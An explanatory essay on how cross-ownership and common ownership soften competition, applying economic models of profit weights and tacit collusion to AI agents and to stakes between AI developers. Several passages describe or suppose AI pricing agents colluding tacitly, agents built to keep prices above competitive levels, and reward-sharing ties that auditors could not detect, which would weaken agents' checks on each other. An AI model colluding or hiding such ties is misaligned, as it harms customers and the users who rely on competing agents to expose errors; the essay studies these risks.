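# Cross-ownership among AI agents and the softening of competition between them

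## What would it mean for AI agents to own parts of one another?

Cross-ownership means that one competitor holds a stake in another, which gives it a claim on part of what the other earns. Common ownership is a looser tie, in which the same outside investor holds stakes in several competitors. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that both arrangements give firms a reason to compete less hard, because some of the profit a firm takes from its rival is then a loss to the firm itself or to its owners.

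An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act, for example by trading, setting prices, writing code or reviewing work. It works for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it should serve. Agents with different principals may compete for customers and catch one another's mistakes. If one agent's earnings depended on another's, both the competition and the checking might weaken. Almost all the evidence on cross-ownership comes from companies, and it should be applied to agents with care because an agent may have no shareholders, managers or legal standing.

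### The idea in economics

The common-ownership hypothesis is the claim that shared shareholders soften competition. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025), a guide for competition lawyers and economists, sets out its central assumption, which is that a firm maximises a weighted sum of its shareholders' profits, including what they earn from other firms. Each shareholder is weighted by their influence over the firm. Competition then softens without any agreement between firms, because each firm's own best move has changed. Economists call this a unilateral effect. It differs from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high, also without agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its prices.

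In an invented example, a price cut by one delivery firm, Red, would add $5 million to Red's profit and take $8 million from its rival Blue's, since Blue would lose customers and have to lower its own prices to keep the rest. Under common ownership, an outside investor holds shares in both firms. If a pension fund owns 10% of each, the cut earns the fund $0.5 million through Red and loses it $0.8 million through Blue, so the fund does better if Red leaves its prices alone. Under cross-ownership, one firm owns part of the other. If Red itself owns 25% of Blue instead, its share of Blue's loss is $2 million, which reduces its gain from the cut to $3 million. Red would still make this cut, but it would lose money on one that added only $1.5 million to its own profit and took the same $8 million from Blue's.

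The pension fund has to influence Red's pricing by voting, talking to the managers, or shaping how Red pays them. When Red itself owns part of Blue, no such influence is needed, because Red loses money on its stake if it takes business from Blue. Even a passive stake, which pays a share of earnings but gives no say in decisions, gives Red less reason to undercut Blue.

The usual measure of either tie is the profit weight, which is how much a firm values one unit of a rival's profit relative to one unit of its own. A firm with a weight of zero ignores the rival's profit, as textbooks assume competitors do, while a weight of one means it values the rival's profit as much as its own, as it would after a merger. Red's 25% stake in Blue gives Red a weight of 0.25 if nothing else connects the two. The weight is harder to calculate for ties through shareholders because it depends on who else owns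 each firm and how much say each owner has. The next section gives the formula.

Ederer and Tecu recount two origins of the idea. Rubinstein and Yaari observed in 1983 that the owners of two competing firms might buy shares in each other's firms. Each firm would then have less incentive to compete, and the pair could earn monopoly profits. Rotemberg reached the same conclusion in 1984 without assuming that investors intend to reduce competition. Investors who dislike risk spread their money over many firms, including competitors, and this weakens those firms' incentive to compete. If every investor held shares in every firm, a whole industry could end up behaving like one monopolist.

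For a long time this worried few policymakers, because few investors held large stakes in several competitors at once. Index funds helped change that. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, so it ends up owning competitors. Ederer and Tecu cite a study in which the average profit weight between S&P 500 firms rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. These figures are calculated from shareholdings on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and don't measure how firms behaved. Critics doubt that assumption. A firm's managers may not share its shareholders' incentives or have the same information, and someone has to overcome those differences before a fund's other holdings can affect prices.

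Cross-ownership among companies has attracted less recent research, but it is not unusual. Writing on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven count between 8 and 14 such links among the world's carmakers in each year since 2007. Carmakers often justify these holdings as a way to share the cost of developing new products. Other carmakers held only 5% to 9% of the average manufacturer's stock, while outside investors with stakes in several carmakers held 31% to 40%. Yet when the three economists treated the carmakers' holdings like those of ordinary outside investors, the average profit weight came out too low by 41% to 105%. A cross-holding also passes along the holder's other ties, so it can connect two firms that have no shareholder in common. These weights, too, are calculated from ownership data, but they suggest that a small stake between competing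 agents may matter more than its size implies.

### Forms that a stake between agents could take

The most literal form of ownership is equity. An agent could direct a company that owns shares in a second company whose business is another agent. It could also hold tokens that pay out part of the other agent's income, using a crypto wallet, which is a blockchain account that anyone with the right key can operate. A smart contract, a program that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules, could make the payments without a person's approval.

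A revenue-sharing contract would have much the same effect without shares. If a travel-booking agent receives 10% of a rival booking agent's revenue, then each time it wins a customer from the rival, it loses 10% of what the rival would have earned from that customer. Unlike a share of profit, a share of revenue pays even while the rival is losing money, so the holder gains from the rival's sales and has little reason to care about the rival's costs.

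Developers can also build the tie in during training, with no money involved. They train many agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to raise a numerical score called the reward. A reward share is a fixed fraction of one learning agent's reward that goes to another. With a share of 20% in both directions, each agent would keep 80% of its own reward and receive 20% of the other's. If the tie outlasted training, it would exist only as a tendency in the agent's behaviour, so an auditor checking accounts and share registers would not find it.

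The agents may also own nothing themselves while the companies behind them own parts of one another. If the company that runs agent A holds a fifth of the company that runs agent B, A's instructions or training could reflect that interest. The critics' doubt about common ownership, that shareholders struggle to make human managers act on a portfolio, is weaker here. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a principal can, at least in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than those of a human delegate. An owner who wanted one agent to compete less aggressively with another could write that into its objective.

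The same chapter gives a reason to doubt that it would be so simple. Designers cannot specify everything they want, and the training methods leave an agent's goals opaque, so nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. An agent might ignore its owner's stake because nobody mentioned it, or come across a stake in a document and act on it when nobody wanted it to.

A stake in a rival changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent's goals take account of the earnings from that stake. Hadfield and Koh observe that developers currently usually train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Such an agent could control a large holding of a rival's tokens and still give the rival's profits zero weight in its decisions. Economists have argued for years about how ownership influences a firm's behaviour through its shareholders and managers. There is much less evidence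 about how training and instructions would lead an agent to take account of what it owns.

A developer can also have a financial interest in two competitors without owning a share of either. If it sells agents to two competing shops, it gains when both find the agents profitable. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that this could lead to collusion, with the seller supplying agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level.

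The limiting case is two agents that work for one owner. If each pursues the owner's total earnings, the profit weight is one, and they have no more reason to undercut each other than two branches of the same shop. But a company might score each agent on its own results, perhaps to make them compete, and then the weight could be close to zero even though the company receives all the earnings. Ownership gives the owner a motive for choosing the agents' objectives, and those objectives determine how much the agents compete.

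### Agents with money, and what the law lets them own

Some of the boldest claims about AI agents with their own funds come from companies that sell the technology for them. *From wallet to company*, a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure firm EigenCloud, describes an agent called Sovra that draws cartoons. The firm says Sovra runs inside a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer that keeps the agent's secrets private), grows its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human intervention. EigenCloud is describing its own product, and it gives no figures for what Sovra earns or holds.

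Tokens are the obvious way to sell shares in such an agent, but a token does not automatically give its holder a stake in the business. EigenCloud concedes that tokens have often been only loosely tied to the businesses they are meant to represent, and that if the founders leave or sell up, holders may have little claim on whatever made the business valuable. The price of such a token could move almost independently of the agent's earnings, in which case a rival that owned it would have no reason to protect those earnings. As a remedy, the firm proposes an agent that verifiably controls all the code, accounts and credentials that make up a digital business, though it calls what exists so far rough prototypes. All of this concerns agents in which other people might invest, and by the firm's account Sovra does not own part of a competing cartoonist.

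An agent may be able to operate a wallet without being able to own anything legally. By default agents have no legal standing to hold assets or sign agreements, as EigenCloud accepts, and an agent without that standing remains an extension of whoever deployed it. According to Hadfield and Koh, AI agents do not yet have the kind of legal identification that lets people and firms make enforceable contracts. People's births are registered, companies register with a state, and a registered company can sue and be sued.

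They see two ways to supply one. Under the first, every agent that enters into a contract would have a registered human or organisation legally accountable for whatever the agent does. This fits poorly with existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and which limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" gives the agent very wide authority. The second way follows the history of the corporation. The law would treat the agent itself as a person, able to sue and be sued, and would require it to hold assets in its own name that a court could seize to pay damages.

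For now, an agent needs a company or a person around it to own shares in the ordinary sense. With a company, the company owns the shares, the agent makes the decisions, and the profits belong to the company's owners. A smart contract partly removes this need because it pays out without a court, but it can only pay from income that passes through the blockchain. If the other side takes its payments by card and declines to share them, an agent with only a key has no one to sue. The second proposal would have an effect that its proponents may not intend. Requiring agents to hold assets so that victims can collect damages would also create agents with something to invest, and they might buy shares in other agents. This is an inference; Hadfield and Koh do not discuss it.

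### Stakes between the companies that build agents

Large ownership ties exist between AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered five companies to hand over documents for its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, gave the three cloud companies significant equity and certain revenue-sharing rights. All three also develop their own AI models, according to an FTC blog post on the study, so these are cases of cross-ownership.

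The sums in that report ($13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google) are long out of date. More recent figures come from three sources. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) is an opinion article. ABI Research, a market-research firm, provides figures on OpenAI's funding round of February 2026.

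| Holder | Developer | Stake | Holder's own business in AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | Nova models, cloud | Lichtenberg |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | Gemini models, cloud | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | roughly 27% | own models, cloud | Sharma |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion, of which $15 billion upfront and the rest conditional | Nova models, cloud | ABI Research |
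| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | chips | ABI Research |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Anthropic | parts of a $26 billion share placement | various | Lichtenberg |

Microsoft's percentage is the least well documented of these. In January 2025, the FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of the nature of Microsoft's ownership, and the 27% figure dates from OpenAI's later restructuring. Amazon's share of Anthropic could grow to 23.6% if Amazon converted all the notes it holds, though a cap limits when it can do so.

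Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, whose seven co-founders keep control through a special share. This limits what the two investors can make Anthropic do, but it doesn't change their own incentives, for the same reason as with Red's passive stake in Blue. By simple arithmetic, Google loses about 13 cents through its holding for each dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic has no matching reason to compete less aggressively with Gemini, because every stake in the table is an investor's stake in a developer. The stakes would be mutual only if Anthropic also owned part of Google.

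Other payments also tie these companies together, but in different ways. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much it uses. Because those sums are fixed, Google does not lose them when Gemini wins one of Claude's customers, unless Anthropic becomes unable to pay. Sales commissions, however, depend on Claude's sales. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee, so a cloud company that steers a customer away from Claude loses that fee. Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are on a similar scale. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that they brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total.

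An investor can also influence a company without formally controlling it. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and the FTC staff note that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Sharma points to trial documents from the crisis of November 2023 in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board.

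Common ownership has also spread. Venture capital firms used to treat backing two direct competitors as taboo. By February 2026, the OpenAI investors Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital both expected to invest in Anthropic too, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft now fit both definitions, because each competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and owns part of both.

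Sharma argues that these crossholdings have already weakened the incentive to compete, but offers no measurements of prices, quality or anything else to support this. Amazon and Google kept building rival models while they were buying into Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence against Sharma's claim, because a company that puts a weight of 0.13 on its rival's profit would still compete, only somewhat less. A stake between developers also does not necessarily affect how their agents behave. Neither the FTC staff nor Lichtenberg reports that any investor has trained or instructed its models to compete less aggressively with those of a company it partly owns.

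Some of these forms already exist, while others are hypothetical. Some developers own stakes in one another, and some outside investors own parts of two competing developers. It is common for two agents to work for one owner, as when one agent writes a company's code and another reviews it. The only support for the existence of agents that manage their own funds is a vendor's claim. Contracts between learning agents exist in the laboratory, where an experiment by Haupt and colleagues, cited by Hadfield and Koh, found that they improved cooperation. Agents that own parts of rival agents, whether in their own names or through companies they run, are hypothetical, as are reward shares between competing commercial agents.

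### What competing agents do for one another's users

Softer competition among delivery firms raises prices. Among AI agents it may do more harm, because one agent's activity can act as a check on another by limiting or exposing its errors and misconduct. Four such checks are at issue. Economists who study common ownership have mostly looked at the last, the loss of customers to a rival, so applying their argument to the first three extends it.

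An agent can report a rival's faults to the user, to the company that runs the rival, or to a regulator. Amazon, which owns a stake in Anthropic worth many billions, may have done something similar. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the US government's crackdown on Anthropic in June 2026 to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If the call was a warning about Anthropic's models, the stake did not keep Amazon quiet. A single case cannot show how often a stake does keep an owner quiet, because warnings that owners withhold do not get into the news.

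An agent can also argue against a rival, for instance by disputing its reasoning before a person they both advise makes a decision. It can offer the user an alternative, such as a second quote or diagnosis, which helps even a user who never switches because the comparison may reveal that the first answer was poor. Finally, an agent can win the rival's customers. If users can tell which agent makes fewer errors, the other loses business, and the prospect of that loss gives the company behind it a reason to fix faults before anyone reports them.

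## How does a stake in a rival change the best move?

Economists treat a stake as a change in what a firm tries to maximise. A firm with no ties maximises its own profit, while a firm with ties to its rivals maximises

πᵢ + Σⱼ κᵢⱼ πⱼ

Here πᵢ is firm i's own profit, πⱼ is rival j's profit, κᵢⱼ is the profit weight firm i puts on rival j, and Σⱼ sums the terms for all rivals. A firm with one rival and a weight of 0.25 would give up a dollar of its own profit only if that added more than four dollars to the rival's.

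### From shareholdings to a profit weight

For ties that run through outside shareholders, Ederer and Tecu give the weight as

κᵢⱼ = (Σₒ γᵢₒ βⱼₒ) / (Σₒ γᵢₒ βᵢₒ)

Both sums run over the shareholders of firm i, each labelled o. The ownership share βᵢₒ is shareholder o's fraction of firm i's profit, and βⱼₒ is the same shareholder's fraction of rival j's profit. The control share γᵢₒ is how much that shareholder's wishes count in firm i's decisions. The numerator is therefore what a dollar of the rival's profit is worth to the people who control firm i, and the denominator is what a dollar of firm i's own profit is worth to them.

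Ownership shares are usually on record, but control shares are harder to measure. Someone with 49% of a company may have little control if one other person owns 51%, but a great deal if thousands of small investors own the rest. Most studies assume that control is proportional to ownership, as under a rule of one share, one vote.

That assumption can matter more than the size of the stake. In the earlier example, the pension fund owns 10% of both delivery firms, Red and Blue. If a founder owns the other 90% of Red and none of Blue, the top line is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the bottom line is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so Red's weight on Blue is about 0.01. If thousands of small investors hold that 90% instead, and none of them owns any of Blue, their squared holdings add up to almost nothing, so the bottom line shrinks to about 0.01 and the weight rises to nearly 1. The fund owns the same 10% in both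 cases, but the formula now treats it as if it fully controlled Red. Very high calculated weights should therefore be viewed with caution when a company's shareholders are scattered.

Two firms can put different weights on each other's profit. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, describes two owners who each hold half of one refiner, one of whom also owns all of a competing refiner. The jointly owned refiner puts a weight of 1 on its competitor's profit, while the competitor puts a weight of ½ on the jointly owned refiner's profit. A weight can exceed 1 if the people in control of a firm own more of its rival than of the firm itself.

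The formula might be simpler for an AI agent, because one person or company may have full control over its objective. The weight is then that party's share of the rival's earnings divided by its share of the agent's earnings. A developer who keeps 20% of what its agent earns and owns 10% of a rival agent would want a weight of 0.5. This is an inference from the formula, and the agent may not apply the weight its developer would choose.

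### A market with two sellers

Suppose that two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and each choose how much to sell. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total amount they sell. Economists call this kind of contest Cournot competition. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂, and firm 1 puts a weight of κ on firm 2's profit, firm 1 maximises

(100 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + κq₂)

Selling one more unit brings in the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price of everything both firms sell. A firm with no stake ignores the part of this loss that falls on its rival, whereas a firm with a stake counts a fraction κ of it. Firm 1's best choice is the quantity at which the gain and the loss balance:

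100 − 2q₁ − (1 + κ)q₂ = 0

If both firms have the same weight, they sell the same amount, and the equation gives 100/(3 + κ) for each.

| Profit weight κ | Each firm sells | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 1/4 | 30.8 | 38.5 | 1,183 | 1,893 |
| 1/3 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Acting unilaterally, the firms reach the monopoly price of 50 with a weight of 1 and cover 40% of the distance to it with a weight of 1/3. At a weight of 1/3, the two sellers together gain 178, and buyers lose 422 in surplus, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

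### Why a 25% stake can count as a third or a quarter

The table includes both 1/4 and 1/3 because economists have derived both weights from the same mutual stakes of 25%. In Reynolds and Snapp's model (*The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*, 1986), each firm's owner gives up a share of the firm's profit to the other side and receives a share of the rival's. With stakes of 25%, the owner of firm 1 receives 0.75π₁ + 0.25π₂. Dividing by 0.75 gives π₁ + π₂/3, so the weight is 1/3. For mutual stakes of size α, the weight is α/(1 − α).

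In *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006), each firm's total profit includes its share of the other firm's total, which in turn includes a share of the first firm's total. If T₁ and T₂ are the totals, then T₁ = π₁ + 0.25T₂ and T₂ = π₂ + 0.25T₁. Solving these equations gives T₁ = (π₁ + 0.25π₂)/0.9375, so the weight on π₂ relative to π₁ is 1/4, the same as the stake.

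Suppose each firm owns 25 percent of the other. If firm 1 earns an extra dollar from its customers, 25 cents of it belong to firm 2. A quarter of those 25 cents belongs to firm 1 again, a quarter of that goes back to firm 2, and so on. In the end, firm 1's outside shareholders have 80 cents and firm 2's have 20. If the payouts stop after one round, the split is 75 to 25. The later rounds return some of firm 1's own dollar to it, so a dollar earned by its rival matters less to it by comparison.

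de Haas and Paha (2020), in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion*, set the two objectives side by side and match them to different arrangements. A single round of payouts describes two people who each own most of one firm and, in their own names, a minority of the other. Circulating payouts describe firms that hold each other's shares. The choice hardly matters for small stakes, but it does for large ones. With mutual stakes of 50%, a single round of payouts gives a weight of 1 and the monopoly price of 50, whereas circulating payouts give a weight of 1/2 and a price of about 43.

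The weight for a pair of AI agents would depend on the wording of their contract. Under the mutual reward share of 20% described earlier, the weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the agents' companies hold 20% of each other and pay out of total income, including dividends received, the weight is 0.2.

### Chains of stakes

With more than two firms, payouts can travel along many routes, and following each dollar by hand becomes hopeless. Gilo and colleagues put all the stakes into a square table, the matrix A, in which row i lists firm i's stakes in each of its rivals. If π is the list of what the firms earn from customers and T is the list of their total profits, then T = π + AT, and therefore

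T = (I − A)⁻¹π

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, and each further term adds one more round of payouts. For two firms, with α₁ as firm 1's stake in firm 2 and α₂ as firm 2's stake in firm 1, the inverse has four entries:

| | From one unit that firm 1 earns | From one unit that firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
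| Added to firm 1's total | 1/(1 − α₁α₂) | α₁/(1 − α₁α₂) |
| Added to firm 2's total | α₂/(1 − α₁α₂) | 1/(1 − α₁α₂) |

Firm 1's weight on firm 2 is α₁, the right-hand entry in its row divided by the left-hand one. With stakes of 25%, these entries are about 0.27 and 1.07. The firms' total profits then add up to more than the firms earn from customers. If each firm earns 50 from customers, each has a total profit of 66.67, for a combined 133.33. But outside shareholders own only 75% of each firm, so they receive 50 from each, or 100 in all.

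The same method measures ties between firms that hold no shares in each other. Suppose Red owns 30% of Green, and Green owns 40% of Blue. A dollar of Blue's profit adds 40 cents to Green's and 12 cents to Red's, so Red has a weight of 0.12 on Blue without holding any Blue shares. Blue's weight on Red is zero. If Green sold its shares in Blue, Red would have more reason to undercut Blue, even though Red's own holdings had not changed. Agents that traded stakes with many others could acquire such weights without anyone intending it.

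### One-sided stakes and price competition

When both firms in the quantity game hold stakes, both gain. If firm 1 owns 25% of firm 2 but firm 2 owns none of firm 1, firm 1 cuts its sales to 27.3 and firm 2 responds by raising its own to 36.4. The price still rises, from 33.3 to 36.4, but firm 1's profit from customers falls from 1,111 to 992, while firm 2's rises to 1,322.

Firm 1 receives a quarter of that 1,322, but it also had to buy the shares. If the sellers foresaw the increase in firm 2's profit, they would have charged for it, and firm 1 would have lost on the deal. Gilo and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Flath that a firm paying such a price can profit from the purchase only if rivals respond to softer competition by competing less aggressively too. Mutual stakes among a minority of firms can also be unprofitable, because outsiders expand as the participants cut back. *On the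 Profitability of Cross-Ownership in Cournot Oligopolies* (2020) finds that in a market of n identical firms, equal stakes among k of them are never profitable, whatever their size, if k is at most (n + 1)/2. In a market of ten firms, at least six would have to take part.

When firms compete on price with somewhat different products, a price increase by one tends to lead the other to raise its price too. Suppose that each firm sells 100 − p + 0.5r, where p is its own price and r its rival's, and that neither has any costs. Without stakes, each charges 66.7 and earns 4,444. If firm 1 acquires 25% of firm 2, it raises its price to 71.2 and firm 2 raises its own to 67.8. Firm 1's profit from its own customers rises to 4,464 and firm 2's to 4,596. Here firm 1 gains even without counting its share of firm 2's profit.

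If the products are identical and the costs are equal, passive stakes have no effect on a single round of price competition. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, so at any price above cost each firm still gains by slightly undercutting the other, and both end up selling at cost. But when costs differ, a high-cost firm with a stake in a low-cost one may do better to let it serve everybody, as Shelegia and Spiegel (2024) point out in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*. Suppose the low-cost firm has no costs, and the other has a cost of 30 per unit and owns 25% of it. The stake raises the most the low-cost firm can charge from 30 to 40, because at 40 the high-cost firm would earn 10 per unit either by undercutting or by staying out and collecting its share of the low-cost firm's profit.

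### How a stake makes collusion easier to sustain

The analysis so far covers a single round. Firms that compete repeatedly may also collude tacitly, and a stake in a rival changes how tempting it is to stop colluding. Gilo and colleagues isolate this effect by studying firms that have equal costs and set prices for identical products, because stakes don't change the outcome of a single round in that setting.

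Suppose a monopolist would earn 100 per period, and two firms that both charge the monopoly price earn 50 each. If one slightly undercuts the other, it earns almost 100 once, and from then on both sell at cost and earn nothing. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the firm's patience, measured by the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Colluding forever is worth 50/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth about 100, so collusion can last if δ is at least 0.5.

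Now let each firm own 25% of the other. Under collusion the outside shareholders of each firm still receive 50 per period. If firm 1 cheats, the firms earn 100 and nothing, and once the payouts have circulated the shareholders of firm 1 have 80 and those of firm 2 have 20. Collusion can last if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 80, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 50/80 = 0.375. For mutual stakes of size α, cheating brings in 100/(1 + α), and the minimum patience is

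(1 − α)/2

With a single round of payouts the same reasoning gives (1 − κ)/2, or 0.333 for stakes of 25%, since κ is then 1/3.

More competitors usually make collusion harder. Without stakes, the minimum discount factor (the weight firms must put on future profits for collusion to last) is 1 − 1/n for n firms, which is 0.75 for four firms and 0.86 for seven. Mutual stakes can reverse this effect. If every firm owns 10% of every other, the minimum rises from 0.66 with four firms to 0.69 with six. It falls slightly with a seventh because each firm then gets so much of its income from the others. The turning point comes when a firm's rivals together own half of it.

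When stakes are unequal, some firms are more tempted to cheat than others, and collusion lasts only if the most tempted firm is willing to go along. Competition lawyers call this firm the maverick. Gilo and colleagues prove that if some firm r buys more of a rival s, collusion never becomes harder to sustain in their model, and that it surely becomes easier under three conditions:

- Every firm in the industry holds a stake in at least one rival.
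- The maverick has a stake in firm r, directly or through a chain, or is itself firm r.
- Firm s is not a maverick.

If any of these fails, the purchase makes no difference. A firm that owns no part of any rival needs as much patience to keep colluding as it did before, so it is a maverick, and the stakes that others hold do not change its incentive to undercut. Likewise, a maverick with no interest in firm r receives nothing from the shares r buys. If r buys into the maverick, whatever flows back to the maverick through r raises its income from colluding and from cheating in the same proportion. A merger would be different, because r could then order the maverick to stop undercutting.

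With two firms, the conditions imply that a one-sided stake does not make tacit collusion easier. If firm 1 owns 25% of firm 2, the minimum discount factor at which firm 1 will collude falls to 0.375, but firm 2's remains 0.5. If the model applied to Google's one-sided stake in Anthropic, the stake would not make tacit collusion easier there either.

The result for one-sided stakes, however, depends on the model's assumption that the firms have equal costs. In *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion under cost asymmetries* (Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev, 2013), the firm with the lowest costs is the maverick, because it can still make money after collusion breaks down. A stake held by that firm alone can then make collusion easier to sustain. Suppose two firms with costs of 0 and 10 per unit face the demand P = 100 − Q and share the market at a price of 50. The low-cost firm earns 1,250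 per period from colluding, 2,500 once from cheating, and 900 per period afterwards by selling at just under its rival's cost. It needs a patience of at least 0.78 to keep colluding. If it owns 25% of the rival, it earns another 250 per period from colluding, and the minimum falls to about 0.63. Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev find that such a stake can also raise the collusive price.

The people who control a firm can have the same effect by buying shares in a rival themselves, and the effect is stronger if they own little of their own firm. Someone who controls a firm through a 50% holding and also owns 10% of its only rival puts a weight of 0.2 on the rival's profit. If they sell half of their holding in the firm but keep control, the weight doubles to 0.4, and the minimum patience falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Gilo and colleagues point to the American car-rental industry, where Ford bought non-voting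 shares in Budget and soon afterwards cut its controlling stake in Hertz from 55% to 49%. They argue that regulators who approve a passive stake should also watch what the buyer does with its own firm.

### How a stake can make collusion harder

Stakes can make the punishment for cheating milder in the quantity game, but not in the price game, where firms sell at cost and earn nothing once collusion breaks down. Malueg (1990), in *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals* (published as a journal article in 1992), studied a repeated quantity game and found that stakes could make collusion easier or harder to sustain. A firm with a stake gains less from cheating, because it bears part of the rival's loss. But it also loses less profit in later periods, because the competition that follows is softer.

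The two effects nearly cancel in a market with demand P = 100 − Q. Without stakes, a firm that cheats gains 156 once and then loses 139 in every later period. With mutual stakes of 25% and a single round of payouts, its owner gains 52 once and then loses 50 per period. Both figures shrink by about two-thirds, so the minimum patience, which is the one-time gain divided by the sum of the gain and the per-period loss, falls only from 0.529 to 0.510. In *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, Pal and Petrakis derive the general formula for this minimum, (3 − 2s)²/(17 − 20s + 4s²), where s is the size of each stake.

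Malueg's destabilising case needs convex demand, in which each further rise in the price drives away fewer buyers than the one before. Even with the extremely convex demand P = (1 − Q)¹⁰, stakes of 25% raise the minimum patience needed for collusion only from about 0.462 to 0.464, and with a power of 5 they lower it slightly. So within this family of demand curves, equal stakes hardly affect whether firms can collude, though they raise the price when firms compete.

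Unequal stakes can have a much larger effect. De Haas and Paha show that a stake can destabilise collusion by making the firm whose shares the rival buys less willing to collude. In the quantity game with P = 100 − Q, suppose that firm 2 buys 10% of firm 1, which owns none of firm 2. Firm 2 would compete less hard after a breakdown, so firm 1 would lose less from one, and the patience it needs to collude rises from 0.53 to 0.72. If firm 2 buys 25%, firm 1 earns 1,322 from ordinary competition but only 1,250 from an equal share of the monopoly profit, so no amount of patience would make it collude on those terms. The firms could offer firm 1 a larger share, and Pal and Petrakis find that unequal stakes no longer make collusion less stable if the firms divide the profit in proportion to what their owners would earn under competition. But the firms would then have to settle on unequal quotas,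 which is harder without talking to each other.

de Haas and Paha also argue that an effective competition authority strengthens the destabilising effect. A fine falls on both firms, so it reduces the dividend that a firm can expect from its rival if it keeps colluding. They extend this even to price competition with identical products. There, however, their condition holds only if the expected fine exceeds each firm's entire profit from colluding, and in that case collusion would not pay anyway.

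Shelegia and Spiegel respond to Malueg that firms would have no reason to acquire stakes if stakes made collusion harder. This seems to overlook other reasons. In the quantity game, mutual stakes of 25% raise each firm's profit from 1,111 to 1,200 even without collusion. Firms also buy stakes to finance a partner or share the cost of a project. And an agent might not have chosen its stake, because a developer had built it into the agent's training.

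Temurshoev and Stakhovych also reach a dissenting result in *Indirect Shareholding and Tacit Collusion*. Their model counts indirect stakes as well as direct ones, and each firm acts on a guess about how its rivals will react. They find that cross-holdings may encourage competition when buyers respond little to price. Together, these models support the unilateral effect more firmly than they support any general claim that stakes help firms collude.

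### Assumptions that an AI agent might break

In these models, the weight a firm gives a rival's profit depends on who receives the firm's money. An agent's weighting depends instead on its objective, which may ignore a stake it holds or include a rival's profit when it holds no stake. Gilo and colleagues note that linking human managers' pay to a rival's profits may work like an investment in the rival, and they suggest that competition authorities should examine such pay. A reward share between learning agents is much closer to this kind of pay than to a shareholding.

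Developers can also choose how patient an agent is. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, set the patience of language-model pricing agents by writing a longer or shorter time horizon into their prompts, and found that unequal patience weakened collusion. The models above give every firm the same discount factor, which depends on the length of a period. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an agent that can change its price every minute has a discount factor of about 0.9999998 per minute. That is far above both 0.5 and 0.375, so two such agents could sustain collusion with or without stakes in each other. An agent that cares only about its current task has a discount factor near zero, below both figures. A stake could still soften its competition, but only through the unilateral effect.

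Even a patient agent may never start colluding, because the minimum patience is only enough for collusion to last once it has begun. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies sellers that learn as they play the repeated quantity game. If they remember enough past rounds, are patient enough and observe each other with little error, some settings of the learning process lead them to collude, even without stakes in one another.

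A firm in these models also knows how much its rival would lose from a price cut. The agents tested by Keppo and colleagues were not told how demand worked and saw only their own prices, sales and profits, plus their competitors' past prices in some versions. Such an agent could not work out how much it would lose through its stake by cutting its price. It might learn this from the payouts, though, since they would show how well the rival was doing. A stake could therefore supply some of the information that collusion requires.

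The models also assume that stakes stay fixed while firms compete, which is reasonable for a carmaker that keeps its shares for years. But an agent that held tradable tokens could sell its stake in a rival just before undercutting it. The profit weight would then be zero when the agent cut its price, so the stake would not restrain it. The effects calculated here would occur only if the stake were hard to sell or the agent did not think of selling it in time.

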